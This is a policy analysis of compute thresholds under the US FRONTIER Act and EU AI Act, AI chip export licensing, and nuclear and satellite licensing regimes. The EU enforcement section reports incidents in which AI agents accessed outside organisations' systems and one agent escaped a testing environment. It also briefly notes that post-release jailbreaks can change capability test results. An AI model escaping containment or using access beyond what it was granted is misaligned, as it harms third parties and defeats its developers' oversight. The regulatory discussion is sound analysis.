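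A US bill and the EU's rules count training compute differently, so the same model could have a different total under each. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced this summer, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. The EU's count also includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data, according to the European Commission's *Recital 111*.

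Companies that modify someone else's model may find it harder to tell whether a regime covers them. According to Slaughter and May, the Commission's guidelines make a company responsible for a modified model if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. The guidelines supply fallback figures because the company may not know the original amount. The FRONTIER Act has no such fraction and adds the compute used in later fine-tuning to that of the original run. A small firm that lightly adapts a very large open model could therefore arguably count as a "frontier developer", although most of the bill's duties would not apply to a firm that small.

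### Company size and the FRONTIER Act

The bill's main duties apply only to two tiers of developer. A "large" frontier developer has had gross revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI-related development spending over the preceding 36 months. A "very large" one has had revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending. Both figures include affiliates and are recalculated on the first day of each month. Large developers would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an independent auditor every year. Very large developers would also be assessed by a licensed verification organisation. The bill separately provides for suspending a model in an emergency.

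A finance department can predict when a developer will cross these thresholds, and a developer that crosses the lower one has at least 90 days to publish its framework. The thresholds also reasonably spare small companies the cost. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. Since a developer has to meet both conditions, a laboratory that spent $12 billion over three years and earned $40 million would be in neither tier, even if it had trained the most capable model in the world. Such a laboratory is plausible, because investors have been willing to fund AI companies for years before they sell anything.

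The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, could change both the compute and the money thresholds by regulation, after public notice and comment. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the conclusion and its basis. A change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication and would apply only to obligations arising after it takes effect.

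The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. Yet the bill requires the official to set them so that they capture the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient algorithms and hardware. If efficiency gains made a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations dangerous, that requirement would call for a lower threshold, which only Congress could provide. The drafters presumably worried that an official would gradually bring the whole industry under the Act. That concern is fair, but they could have addressed it by allowing reductions subject to a longer delay or a vote in Congress.

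### The European presumption and the right to rebut it

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model faces stricter rules if it presents "systemic risk", which depends on its capabilities. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have the relevant capabilities. Unlike the FRONTIER Act's threshold, which is ten times as high, this one only creates a presumption. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU threshold but below the FRONTIER Act's.

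The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the procedure. A developer has to notify the Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of its model meeting the capability condition or of learning that it will. The duty can therefore arise before training finishes if the model is expected to pass 10²⁵ floating-point operations. With the notification, the developer may argue that the model's specific characteristics mean it exceptionally does not present systemic risks. The burden of proof is on the developer, and the Commission rejects arguments that are not "sufficiently substantiated".

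The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It must consider the criteria in *Annex XIII* of the EU AI Act, which include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the compute used, the kinds of input and output the model handles, benchmark results and market reach. The annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. It gives no formula for combining the criteria, so the developer of a small but widely used model can tell that the Commission might designate it, but probably can't predict whether it will.

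A developer with objective, detailed and new reasons can ask for reassessment six months after designation, and every six months after that. As worded, this right belongs only to developers whose models the Commission designated under Annex XIII. A developer covered through the compute presumption has its main chance to object when it notifies the Commission. The Commission must also publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

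### Powers and safeguards in Brussels

Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may request that a developer comply with its obligations, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that ignores a request can be fined. The Commission may request risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on withdrawal omits this condition, so a request under it need only meet the general test of being "necessary and appropriate". Before the Commission makes a request, its AI Office, which supervises models, may open a structured dialogue in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

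Article 94 of the Act gives developers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product supervision. The authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company what remedies are available. It must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before it acts, but in urgent cases it can hear the company afterwards. The Commission must also send the developer its preliminary findings before imposing a fine. By comparison, Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with the June order.

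A developer can challenge a binding decision before the EU's General Court, normally within two months, and can appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice. The decision stays in force during the challenge unless the court suspends it. The EU courts can cancel or change a fine, but they defer more to the Commission on complex technical assessments. In a case under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, ByteDance argued that TikTok should escape designation as a "gatekeeper" although it met the size thresholds. The General Court rejected the challenge in July 2024, which suggests that rebutting a numerical presumption under the AI Act will also be difficult. However, the Digital Markets Act sets a higher standard for rebuttal than the AI Act does, so the ruling is only a limited guide to how the court would decide an AI Act case.

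The amendments in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July 27, left the classification rules for models and the Commission's powers over them unchanged. They added detailed procedures for certain AI systems, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model. In those cases the company can see the AI Office's file, subject to confidentiality, and the Office must publish its final decisions. Lawmakers did not spell out the same rights for a company defending the underlying model, which is odd, because withdrawing a model would usually do more damage than withdrawing one product built on it.

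The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, require corrective measures, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Mätzler. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) says that requests went to more than 30 companies on September 1.

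A Commission spokesman said on September 11 that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By mid-October, the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents gained access to outside organisations' systems. It had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. One difficulty may be that OpenAI's agent escaped from a testing environment, while the Act mostly regulates models that a developer has put on the market. A model far above 10²⁵ operations can still be at a stage that the law does not cover, so a compute threshold does not settle the question.

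### Why compute thresholds age

The figure of 10²⁶ operations goes back at least to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked by President Trump. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that, as developers learn to use compute more efficiently, the amount needed for a given level of language-model performance halves roughly every eight months. If that pace has held, a developer could now match a late-2023 model that took 10²⁶ operations with about 4 × 10²⁴, which is below even the European threshold.

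DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, competed with the best American models of its day, though its training used only about a third of the compute set as the European threshold. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Developers can also improve a finished model by letting it reason for longer before answering, and a training threshold does not count that compute.

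A fixed threshold also becomes too broad as chips get cheaper, because developers of unremarkable models start to cross it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update although experts and EU governments had urged one. An internal note had listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). At the end of July, the text in force still set the threshold at 10²⁵.

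The EU AI Act requires the Commission to raise or lower the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, then has three months to object. The FRONTIER Act's increase-only rule would allow unremarkable models to be excluded, but it would not allow the threshold to be lowered to cover a capable model trained with less compute, like DeepSeek's.

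### What a capability test adds, and what it costs

If regulators worry that a model can write cyberattacks, it makes sense to test whether it can. A capability test would cover an efficient model that a compute threshold misses and exempt a large but harmless one. It can also take safeguards into account. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ only in their safeguards, so no compute threshold could treat them differently.

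A disadvantage of capability tests is that the developer gets the result only after paying for the training. The result also depends partly on how hard the testers try. A model that fails a hacking task with a simple prompt may succeed with better tools and a hundred attempts. Two competent laboratories can therefore reach different results for the same model, and a jailbreak discovered after release can change the result.

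The European definition adds a further uncertainty because it defines high-impact capabilities as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. Whether a developer's model qualifies therefore depends partly on what competitors release. On a literal reading, a model could drop out of the category as the frontier advances without becoming any less dangerous. The compute presumption reduces this problem in practice, which is a good reason to keep it as a first filter even though it measures risk poorly.

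### Fair notice

In the United States, the fair-notice rule, which comes from due process, bars the government from punishing a company without reasonable warning of what the law required. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside findings against broadcasters because the regulator had changed its indecency policy after the broadcasts. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), the federal appeals court in Washington threw out a fine because the company could not have identified the agency's interpretation from the regulations with "ascertainable certainty". Courts tolerate more vagueness in business regulation than in criminal laws or limits on speech, partly because companies can ask the regulator what a rule means.

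None of this requires a numerical threshold. A capability test could give fair notice if the government published the abilities that matter, the testing method and the score that triggers a duty, and if the duty began only after the developer had the result. A penalty for releasing a model would be much harder to defend if the test it failed was designed after the release. The same problem would arise if Congress made Executive Order 14409 compulsory as it stands. According to the Congressional Research Service, the order leaves "covered frontier model" undefined and relies on a classified benchmark to identify one.

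EU law has a similar principle of legal certainty, under which rules must be clear and their effects foreseeable. The Commission's guidelines help because it says it will base its enforcement on them. But they are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges. A developer that follows the guidelines on counting compute has a good defense if the Commission challenges it, but a court that reads the Act more strictly might still rule against it.

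Designation by letter or decision meets the basic requirement of notice if it applies only from the day the company receives it. But American courts also object to rules so open-ended that officials can enforce them arbitrarily, and the June order looks weaker on this point. Anthropic knew on the evening of June 12 exactly which transfers required a licence, but neither it nor any other developer could have learned from the export regulations how capable a model had to be before Commerce would send such a letter.

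## How export licences for AI chips are decided

An exporter whose chip exceeds the performance thresholds needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before shipping it to China or some other countries. BIS has a detailed procedure for these applications, with a time limit at almost every step. But for the most advanced chips, the outcome usually depends more on the review policy BIS sets before anyone applies than on this procedure.

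### Review policies

Under a presumption of approval, officials grant the licence unless they find a particular reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to make an exception. Case-by-case review has no default, so officials weigh the product, the buyer and the intended use. BIS can still approve an application that faces a presumption of denial, but applications take work to prepare, and few companies apply if they expect to be refused.

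When the Bureau of Industry and Security moved H200-class chips to case-by-case review in January 2026, it predicted about 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when they do not face a presumption of denial. Refusal rates are a poor guide to how strict the system is because they leave out sales that companies gave up on without applying.

The policy also depends on the route and the buyer's ownership. The January rule relaxes it only for exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Applications to send H200s to China from a warehouse in Singapore, or to sell them to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia, still face a presumption of denial. On paper, a Chinese company therefore has a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shenzhen than for one in Malaysia, which is hard to explain on security grounds.

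### From filing to decision

Suppose an American company wants to sell 10,000 H200s to a cloud provider in Shanghai. It must first classify the chip. This is easy for the H200, which is far above the control threshold. An exporter in doubt can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which has 14 days to answer. The company then files its application electronically. The review period starts only when BIS registers the application, and BIS can return a deficient one without registering it.

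*Part 750*, the export regulations on processing applications, gives BIS nine days to approve a licence application, announce that it intends to refuse it, ask for missing information, or refer it to other agencies. The Defense, State and Energy departments can review any application. The regulation still names a fourth reviewer, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which closed in 1999. BIS controls AI chips partly for "regional stability", one of the Defense Department's main concerns, so Defense is likely to want to review applications to export them to China.

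Each agency has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. An agency that recommends denial must give its reasons and cite the statute and regulation behind them. If an agency doesn't respond in time, BIS treats it as having no objection. When the agencies disagree, the case moves up through a series of committees.

| Step | Who acts | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
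| First processing | BIS | 9 | 9 |
| Recommendations | Defense, State, Energy | 30 | 39 |
| Decision on a disagreement | Chair of the Operating Committee | 14 | 53 |
| Time to appeal | Any agency that disagrees | 5 | 58 |
| Majority vote | Advisory Committee on Export Policy | 11 | 69 |
| Time to appeal | Any agency that disagrees | 5 | 74 |
| Majority vote | Export Administration Review Board | 11 | 85 |
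| Time to appeal to the President | Any agency that disagrees | 5 | 90 |

The steps add up to 90 days, the period in which BIS must resolve an application or refer it to the President. The regulation sets no deadline for the President. A Senate-confirmed appointee must sign the first appeal, and the head of the agency must sign later ones. This presumably encourages officials to settle most disagreements early.

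The exporter can give the Operating Committee information in person, but only an agency can appeal to the next level. If all the agencies want to refuse, the case never reaches a committee because there is no disagreement to resolve.

The 90-day period can take much longer than 90 calendar days because BIS does not count time spent waiting for the applicant to answer questions or agree to conditions. It also excludes time spent on properly requested checks on the buyer abroad and on getting assurances from a foreign government. If the foreign government blocks a check, officials take that into account when deciding the application.

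An approved licence normally lasts four years. It covers only the buyers, uses, quantity and value stated in the application, and BIS can attach further conditions.

### Refusal, appeal and revocation

If BIS intends to refuse a licence, it must write to the applicant within five days of deciding. The letter gives the legal basis, any changes that would make BIS reconsider, and the name of an official who can discuss the case. BIS must also explain the specific considerations behind the refusal, but only as far as national security and foreign policy allow.

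The applicant has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS says by the 45th day that it has changed its decision, the refusal becomes final without further notice. The applicant then has another 45 days to appeal.

The appeal goes to the Under Secretary who runs BIS. That official must give written reasons but has no fixed deadline, and the decision is final. Jeffrey Kessler, who holds the post, has publicly defended the H200 policy, so an exporter that objects to how BIS applied it would be appealing to one of the policy's main advocates. The appeal is not an independent review, but it could still correct a factual mistake about a buyer.

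The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can revise, suspend or revoke any licence without notice. It also treats a licence as void from the start if the applicant made a false or misleading statement to get it.

### The H200 rule and the 25% payment

BIS wrote many of the conditions for H200-class chips into the January rule. To get case-by-case review, the exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any order from an American customer. Total sales to China and Macau, measured in processing performance, cannot exceed half of what American customers have received since the chip's launch.

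The exporter must also describe how the buyer screens its customers and protects its building. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must list any intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. An American laboratory with no stake in the sale must test a sample from every shipment.

Another condition requires the exporter to verify that neither the cloud provider nor its customers will transfer the weights of models the customers train on rented chips to undisclosed users without BIS's permission. Read literally, this would prohibit a Chinese laboratory that rents the chips from publishing its model's weights, although BIS would have little power over the laboratory if it published them anyway.

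Some of these promises are hard for an exporter to keep. Nvidia would have to certify that chip factories will not divert capacity from American users to make chips for China, but Nvidia does not own the factories. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* identifies the risk of making such a certification as a drawback of the new policy. The risk is serious because a misleading certification can void the licence after the chips have shipped.

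President Trump had announced in December 2025 that the government would allow the sales in exchange for a 25% fee, JD Supra reports. This created two legal problems, because ECRA forbids charging a fee for considering a licence application and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

When BIS changed its licensing policy, the administration also raised import tariffs on chips within the same performance thresholds, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Nvidia's supplier makes the H200 in Taiwan. The January rule requires testing in the United States, so chips going from Taiwan to China must first enter the country, where the tariff applies. This may also be why the rule covers only exports from the United States.

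A court might decide that the tariff is in substance an export tax, but someone would have to bring the case. The company paying the tariff usually wants the licence, so it has little reason to sue. The payment also weakens the security argument for the conditions, because paying the Treasury a quarter of a chip's price does not reduce any help the chip would give the Chinese military.

The administration defends controlled sales by arguing that they have a security benefit of their own. In a BIS press release, Kessler said that selling H200s to China under these conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". This is a reasonable argument for allowing some sales, but it gives no reason for the government to take a share of the proceeds.

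### Data centres and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

A large data centre may buy chips from several exporters over several years, so a separate licence for each shipment would be slow and unpredictable. In October 2024, BIS made an alternative, validated end-user status, available to data centres in certain countries. A data centre must first meet strict requirements for physical and computer security. American exporters can then ship approved items to it without individual licences, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

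BIS is supposed to resolve a request for validated end-user status within 30 days. A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments must agree unanimously to grant the status, but can revoke it by majority vote. In August 2025, BIS announced that it would withdraw the status from Samsung's and SK Hynix's chip factories in China, with 120 days' notice. Anyone financing a data centre that depends on this status would have reason to worry that it could be withdrawn too.

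The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences for advanced chips almost worldwide. BIS stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025 and promised a replacement. According to Morrison Foerster, companies were unsure for the next 18 months which parts still applied.

In guidance of May 31, 2026, BIS (2026) said that exporters still needed a licence to supply chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies put them. Suspending the Diffusion Rule had not affected this requirement because it came from an earlier rule, which Greenberg Traurig dates to November 2023.

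BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, comes closest to being a replacement. It removes the worldwide licence requirement, restores the earlier, shorter list of countries, and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in those five countries if the exporter reports the sales. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

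The press release from BIS (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. One argument for giving BIS so much discretion is that its staff understand chips and their buyers, but that argument is weaker if other officials write the rules.

### Renting chips, and three bills in Congress

The export controls did not cover renting chips, because the chips stayed where they were and only data crossed the border. A Chinese company therefore needed a licence to install its own chips in Malaysia, but not to rent identical ones from a Malaysian data centre.

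The November rule narrows this gap by making a chip's licence depend on who will rent the chip. BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading one network over several buildings. It reviews applications case by case and exempts systems that recommend products to shoppers or posts to social media users.

Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That gives them 90 days, the same time BIS allows itself to decide an application, so an operator that applied on the first day could still be waiting at the deadline. Morrison Foerster also calls the rule's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable, so some operators may be unsure whether applying would amount to admitting a past violation.

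The rule still applies only to chips that have been exported, so it appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips located in Virginia. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, would let the Commerce Department require a licence for remote use of chips, wherever they are.

AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) lists three bills in the House's text of the annual defence bill, and that bill is not among them. It cites a Bloomberg report of December 8 that Congress was on track to pass the three within days, with support from both parties. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first backed stronger chip restrictions on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

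The Chip Security Act deals with smuggling. In March, a House committee passed a version that would give the Commerce Department a year to require a way of checking whether an exported chip has gone somewhere it should not. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements, and location signals from the chip as the options.

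One way to check a chip's location is to send it a message and time the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler could make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but could not make the signal travel faster.

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." The March text requires only feasible techniques, so the dispute over feasibility would probably continue at the Commerce Department after the bill passed.

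Rehman (2026), a self-described layperson, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill provides for "periodic" rather than random inspections. An operator that knows when inspectors are coming can hide what it has done.

The AI Overwatch Act would affect the licensing procedure more directly than the Match Act, which mainly concerns the machines that make chips. Under the version introduced in December 2025, Congress would have 30 days to review licences for advanced chips going to China and a few other countries, and could block a licence even if every agency supported it.

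### Deadlines, secrecy and the case for discretion

An exporter can do very little if BIS misses its 90-day limit. The application is not automatically approved, and because Congress exempted BIS from most court review, the exporter cannot bring the usual lawsuit over unreasonable delay. The procedure's only default applies to the reviewing agencies, which lose the chance to object if they are late. In August 2025, Reuters reported that thousands of applications were stuck at BIS, and an official told Reuters that the backlog was the longest in more than thirty years. In fiscal 2023, applications took an average of 38 days.

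Any review by several agencies causes some delay. In 2001, GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, found that such reviews significantly affected processing times at both the State and Commerce departments. State took an average of 23 days to decide applications it handled alone. But several agencies can catch problems that one would miss, because the Defense Department, for example, may know something about a buyer that BIS does not.

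The government also has a good reason to reject automatic approval. If BIS missed a deadline, thousands of chips could go to a front company for the Chinese army, and nobody could get them back. That reason is much weaker when the buyer is a Brazilian bank that wants a few servers, so BIS could accept automatic approval for small orders from low-risk buyers without much danger.

ECRA also keeps licence applications confidential unless the Commerce Secretary decides that disclosure is in the national interest. This protects exporters, whose applications reveal their customers and prices, and makes it harder for smugglers to learn which cover stories succeed. But an exporter that is denied a licence cannot find out whether BIS approved a similar sale by a competitor.

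BIS has a similar defence for giving little detail when it refuses a licence, since telling an exporter why BIS distrusts a buyer could reveal an intelligence source. However, several of the H200 conditions concern American supply and factory capacity, and BIS could usually explain a refusal on those grounds without revealing secrets.

Discretion is useful in chip licensing because officials can approve a sale to one buyer and refuse it to another, or limit the quantity and require better security. A simple ban allows none of this. An exporter planning a shipment months ahead can usually wait for a slow decision. Anthropic could not have used the same procedure for Fable 5 in June, because it would have needed immediate permission for an enormous number of foreign users.

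## Licensing of nuclear reactors and imaging satellites

Exporters of AI chips apply for licences in confidence and can rarely challenge a refusal in court. Two other American licensing systems for dual-use technology are much more open. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors, and the Commerce Department licenses private satellites that photograph the Earth. Both agencies publish their criteria, and applicants can challenge their decisions in court. The NRC decides whether a reactor is safe enough, while Commerce mostly considers whether someone else already sells the same images. Foreign competitors don't need an American licence, a problem that Commerce's approach addresses and that AI regulators also face.

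### What a reactor applicant has to prove

To license a reactor under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the NRC must find that it will provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". Congress did not define the phrase, but it does not mean zero risk. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), a federal appeals court held that the agency may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires. The NRC may weigh costs only when it asks for more safety than adequate protection requires.

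Applicants can work with such a vague standard because the NRC has translated much of it into numerical limits. Under a long-standing rule for water-cooled reactors, the metal tubes around the fuel must stay below 2,200°F (about 1,204°C) if the reactor loses its coolant. Under another rule, a person at the edge of the site must not receive more than 25 rem of radiation in any two hours after a hypothetical major accident. Engineers can calculate both figures before construction begins.

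Regulators took years to set numerical limits for reactors. The Atomic Energy Commission, the predecessor of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, licensed the first commercial reactors in the 1950s largely on expert judgment and issued general design criteria only in 1971. At the end of 1973, it lowered its interim fuel temperature limit of 2,300°F after more than a hundred days of public hearings, in which some of the government's own experts doubted the calculations behind the interim limit.

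The application includes a safety analysis, which describes the site, the design and how the plant would respond to accidents. NRC staff ask written questions, do some of the calculations themselves and publish a safety evaluation. An independent advisory committee also reviews the design, and other NRC staff assess the environmental effects. On the traditional route, the company needs a permit to build and then a licence to operate. Since 1989, companies have also been able to apply for both at once and to use a design the NRC has already certified.

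The "backfit" rule gives owners of licensed plants some security. The NRC normally can't demand changes to a plant unless they would substantially improve safety and justify their cost. It can still demand changes that are necessary for adequate protection, without meeting that test.

### Hearings, and who can sue

Section 2239 of title 42 of the US Code requires the NRC to hold a hearing at the request of "any person whose interest may be affected", and to admit that person as a party. An opponent usually has 60 days after the NRC announces the application to request a hearing. The NRC generally accepts that people living within about 50 miles of a proposed power reactor have an interest, but they must also raise at least one specific objection, backed by facts or an expert, that could change the outcome. A board of three judges, typically a lawyer and two technical specialists, hears the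 dispute, and the losing side can appeal to the commissioners.

A party then has 60 days to petition a federal appeals court, according to the law firm Goldberg Segalla. The court applies arbitrary-and-capricious review, but the Supreme Court said in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983) that judges should be at their "most deferential" when the NRC makes predictions at the frontiers of science. A regulator of AI models would probably ask for the same deference.

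The right to challenge an NRC license in court depends on having been a party to the licensing proceeding. Texas lost *NRC v. Texas* at the Supreme Court in 2025 because it had not been one. The NRC had licensed a company to store spent nuclear fuel in west Texas, and the state had only submitted comments. Fasken, a local oil and land company, had asked to intervene, but the NRC refused because it found that Fasken raised no material dispute. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld that refusal, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Texas and Fasken then sued in the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Texas. That court heard the case under an exception for agencies that exceed their authority, disagreeing with four other appeals courts, Holland & Knight (2025) report.

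The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three, holding that only a "party aggrieved" can challenge an NRC licence and that only the applicant and successful intervenors are parties. The majority therefore did not decide whether the NRC had the power to license the site.

Pacific Legal Foundation's *What the Court got wrong in NRC v. Texas* objects that the NRC controls access to its own proceedings, and so decides who can sue it. Eleven parties tried to intervene in the proceeding behind that case. The foundation litigates against federal agencies and is not neutral, but the criticism is a good one. A person the NRC turns away can still challenge the refusal in court, as Fasken did. This gives some protection, though the court then looks mainly at whether the person's objection met the NRC's admission rules, and may never review the licence itself.

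A licensing statute for models could not simply copy these provisions, because a model's users and the potential victims of a cyberattack are everywhere, so a 50-mile radius would not identify who is affected. If any affected person could demand a hearing, a competitor could use one to delay a launch. If only the developer could take part, a customer such as Legion LegalTech would have no right to sue over a suspension, and the developer might settle, as Anthropic did in June. Congress would probably have to name the groups that can take part, which it did not do for reactors.

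### Immediate shutdown orders

The NRC can also suspend a licence by order. It must describe the violation or hazard, and the owner can demand a hearing. The order normally takes effect later, but the NRC can make it effective immediately if public health, safety or interest requires this, or if the violation was wilful. The owner can then ask the licensing board to rule quickly that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error".

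In March 1987, for example, the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after finding that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The reactors stayed off for about two years. The owner lost the plant's power immediately, just as Anthropic lost its models in June, but the owner knew what it had done wrong and had a procedure for contesting the order.

### Time, fees and the reforms since 2024

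Reactor licensing takes years. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia took almost four years to license, from March 2008 to February 2012, and the first of them entered service in 2023. NuScale, which designs small reactors, applied for design approval at the end of 2016 and received it in 2020. TerraPower applied in March 2024 to build a reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming, and received a permit about two years later. C3 Newsmag's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* lists TerraPower's permit as the first in decades for a commercial advanced reactor.

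Applicants pay the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for the time its staff spend reviewing their applications. The NRC charged $318 an hour in fiscal 2025, so a review that took 50,000 hours would cost $15.9 million. The ADVANCE Act, which Congress passed in 2024 with bipartisan support, cut the hourly rate for advanced reactors to $148 starting in October 2025, which would reduce the cost of the same review to $7.4 million. Preparing an application costs much more than either figure. NuScale said it had spent more than $500 million preparing its application.

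President Trump went further in May 2025. *Executive Order 14300* (2025) directs the NRC to cut staff and to adopt time limits of 18 months for deciding on a new reactor and one year for deciding whether an existing one may keep running. The order's text, published by the White House as *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, also reduces the advisory committee to its legal minimum and directs it to concentrate on "truly novel or noteworthy" issues.

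The same order gave the NRC 18 months, until November 23, 2026, to finish rewriting its rules. The agency had 33 rules in progress this spring, compared with the usual three to six a year, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear EOs* (2026). An NRC official said work that normally takes five to seven years would take about two, but the chairman, Ho Nieh, warned that some final rules might miss the date. Power Magazine reported that by May the agency had finalised five of the 27 rules it planned under the order and had proposed new rules, including some for contested hearings.

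The consequence of missing a deadline matters more than the deadline's length. The order directs the NRC to cap the hourly fees it can recover, so a late review would cost the agency money, though the applicant would still have to wait. This is a stronger incentive than the chip-licensing deadline, which BIS can miss without penalty, and it avoids the danger of licensing an unsafe reactor by default. But it also rewards staff at a shrinking agency for finishing reviews quickly, whether or not they have done them well.

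Some developers can now avoid the NRC for their first reactor. In 2025 the Department of Energy created a pilot programme that uses the department's own authority over demonstration reactors, and chose eleven projects. It aimed for at least three designs to achieve a sustained chain reaction by July 4, 2026. The department both promotes and approves these reactors. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because it did the same. CAISI, the AI testing office, has a milder version of this conflict because it belongs to a department whose job is to promote American business.

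An 18-month limit on reviews, though fast for a reactor, would be too slow to be useful for a model. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and released Mythos 5 two months later. An 18-month review of the first model, starting on the day it was announced, would end in October 2027, 16 months after the release of Mythos 5.

### Why Commerce stopped ranking satellites by risk

Congress authorised the licensing of private imaging satellites in the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992, before any existed. The Commerce Department issues the licences through NOAA, its weather and oceans agency. Under rules from 2006, officials from several departments negotiated the conditions for each satellite in private. An applicant could wait up to 120 days, or longer if the government wanted more time, and then receive restrictions it had not known about, such as limits on image sharpness.

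This worked reasonably well while American companies had few rivals, but by 2020 more than 40 other countries had imaging satellites. NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), the notice that replaced the old rules, gives the example of radar satellites, which can take images through cloud. American licensees could not collect radar images at a resolution finer than 0.5 metres, while some foreign companies sold them at 0.24 metres. The restriction no longer kept anything hidden, and some operators had arguably moved abroad because of rules like it.

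Commerce first tried to fix this by publishing its risk criteria in a 2019 draft rule, which listed technical features that would make a satellite "high-risk". Companies welcomed the openness but objected that nearly every commercial satellite would count as high-risk, and that a list in a regulation would be too rigid to keep up with the technology. Commerce could have loosened the criteria, but it concluded that it would then have to keep amending them, which is much the same problem as with a fixed compute threshold.

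The final rule replaces the ranking by risk with three tiers, based on who else can supply images comparable to each satellite's.

| Tier | Who else supplies comparable images | What the government can impose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone outside American licensing, usually a foreign company | Basic conditions, mostly ones required by statute |
| 2 | Only other American licensees | The same, plus temporary limits in a crisis |
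| 3 | Nobody | The same as Tier 2, plus temporary conditions written for that satellite |

Images count as "available" if a private buyer can readily and consistently get them. Two images are "substantially the same" if one is a market substitute for the other, considering factors such as resolution, how often the satellite passes over and which wavelengths it records. The Commerce Department looks at the best images a satellite could produce, regardless of what its owner plans to sell. It treats a satellite whose camera can resolve one metre as a one-metre system, even if the company promises to sell only five-metre images.

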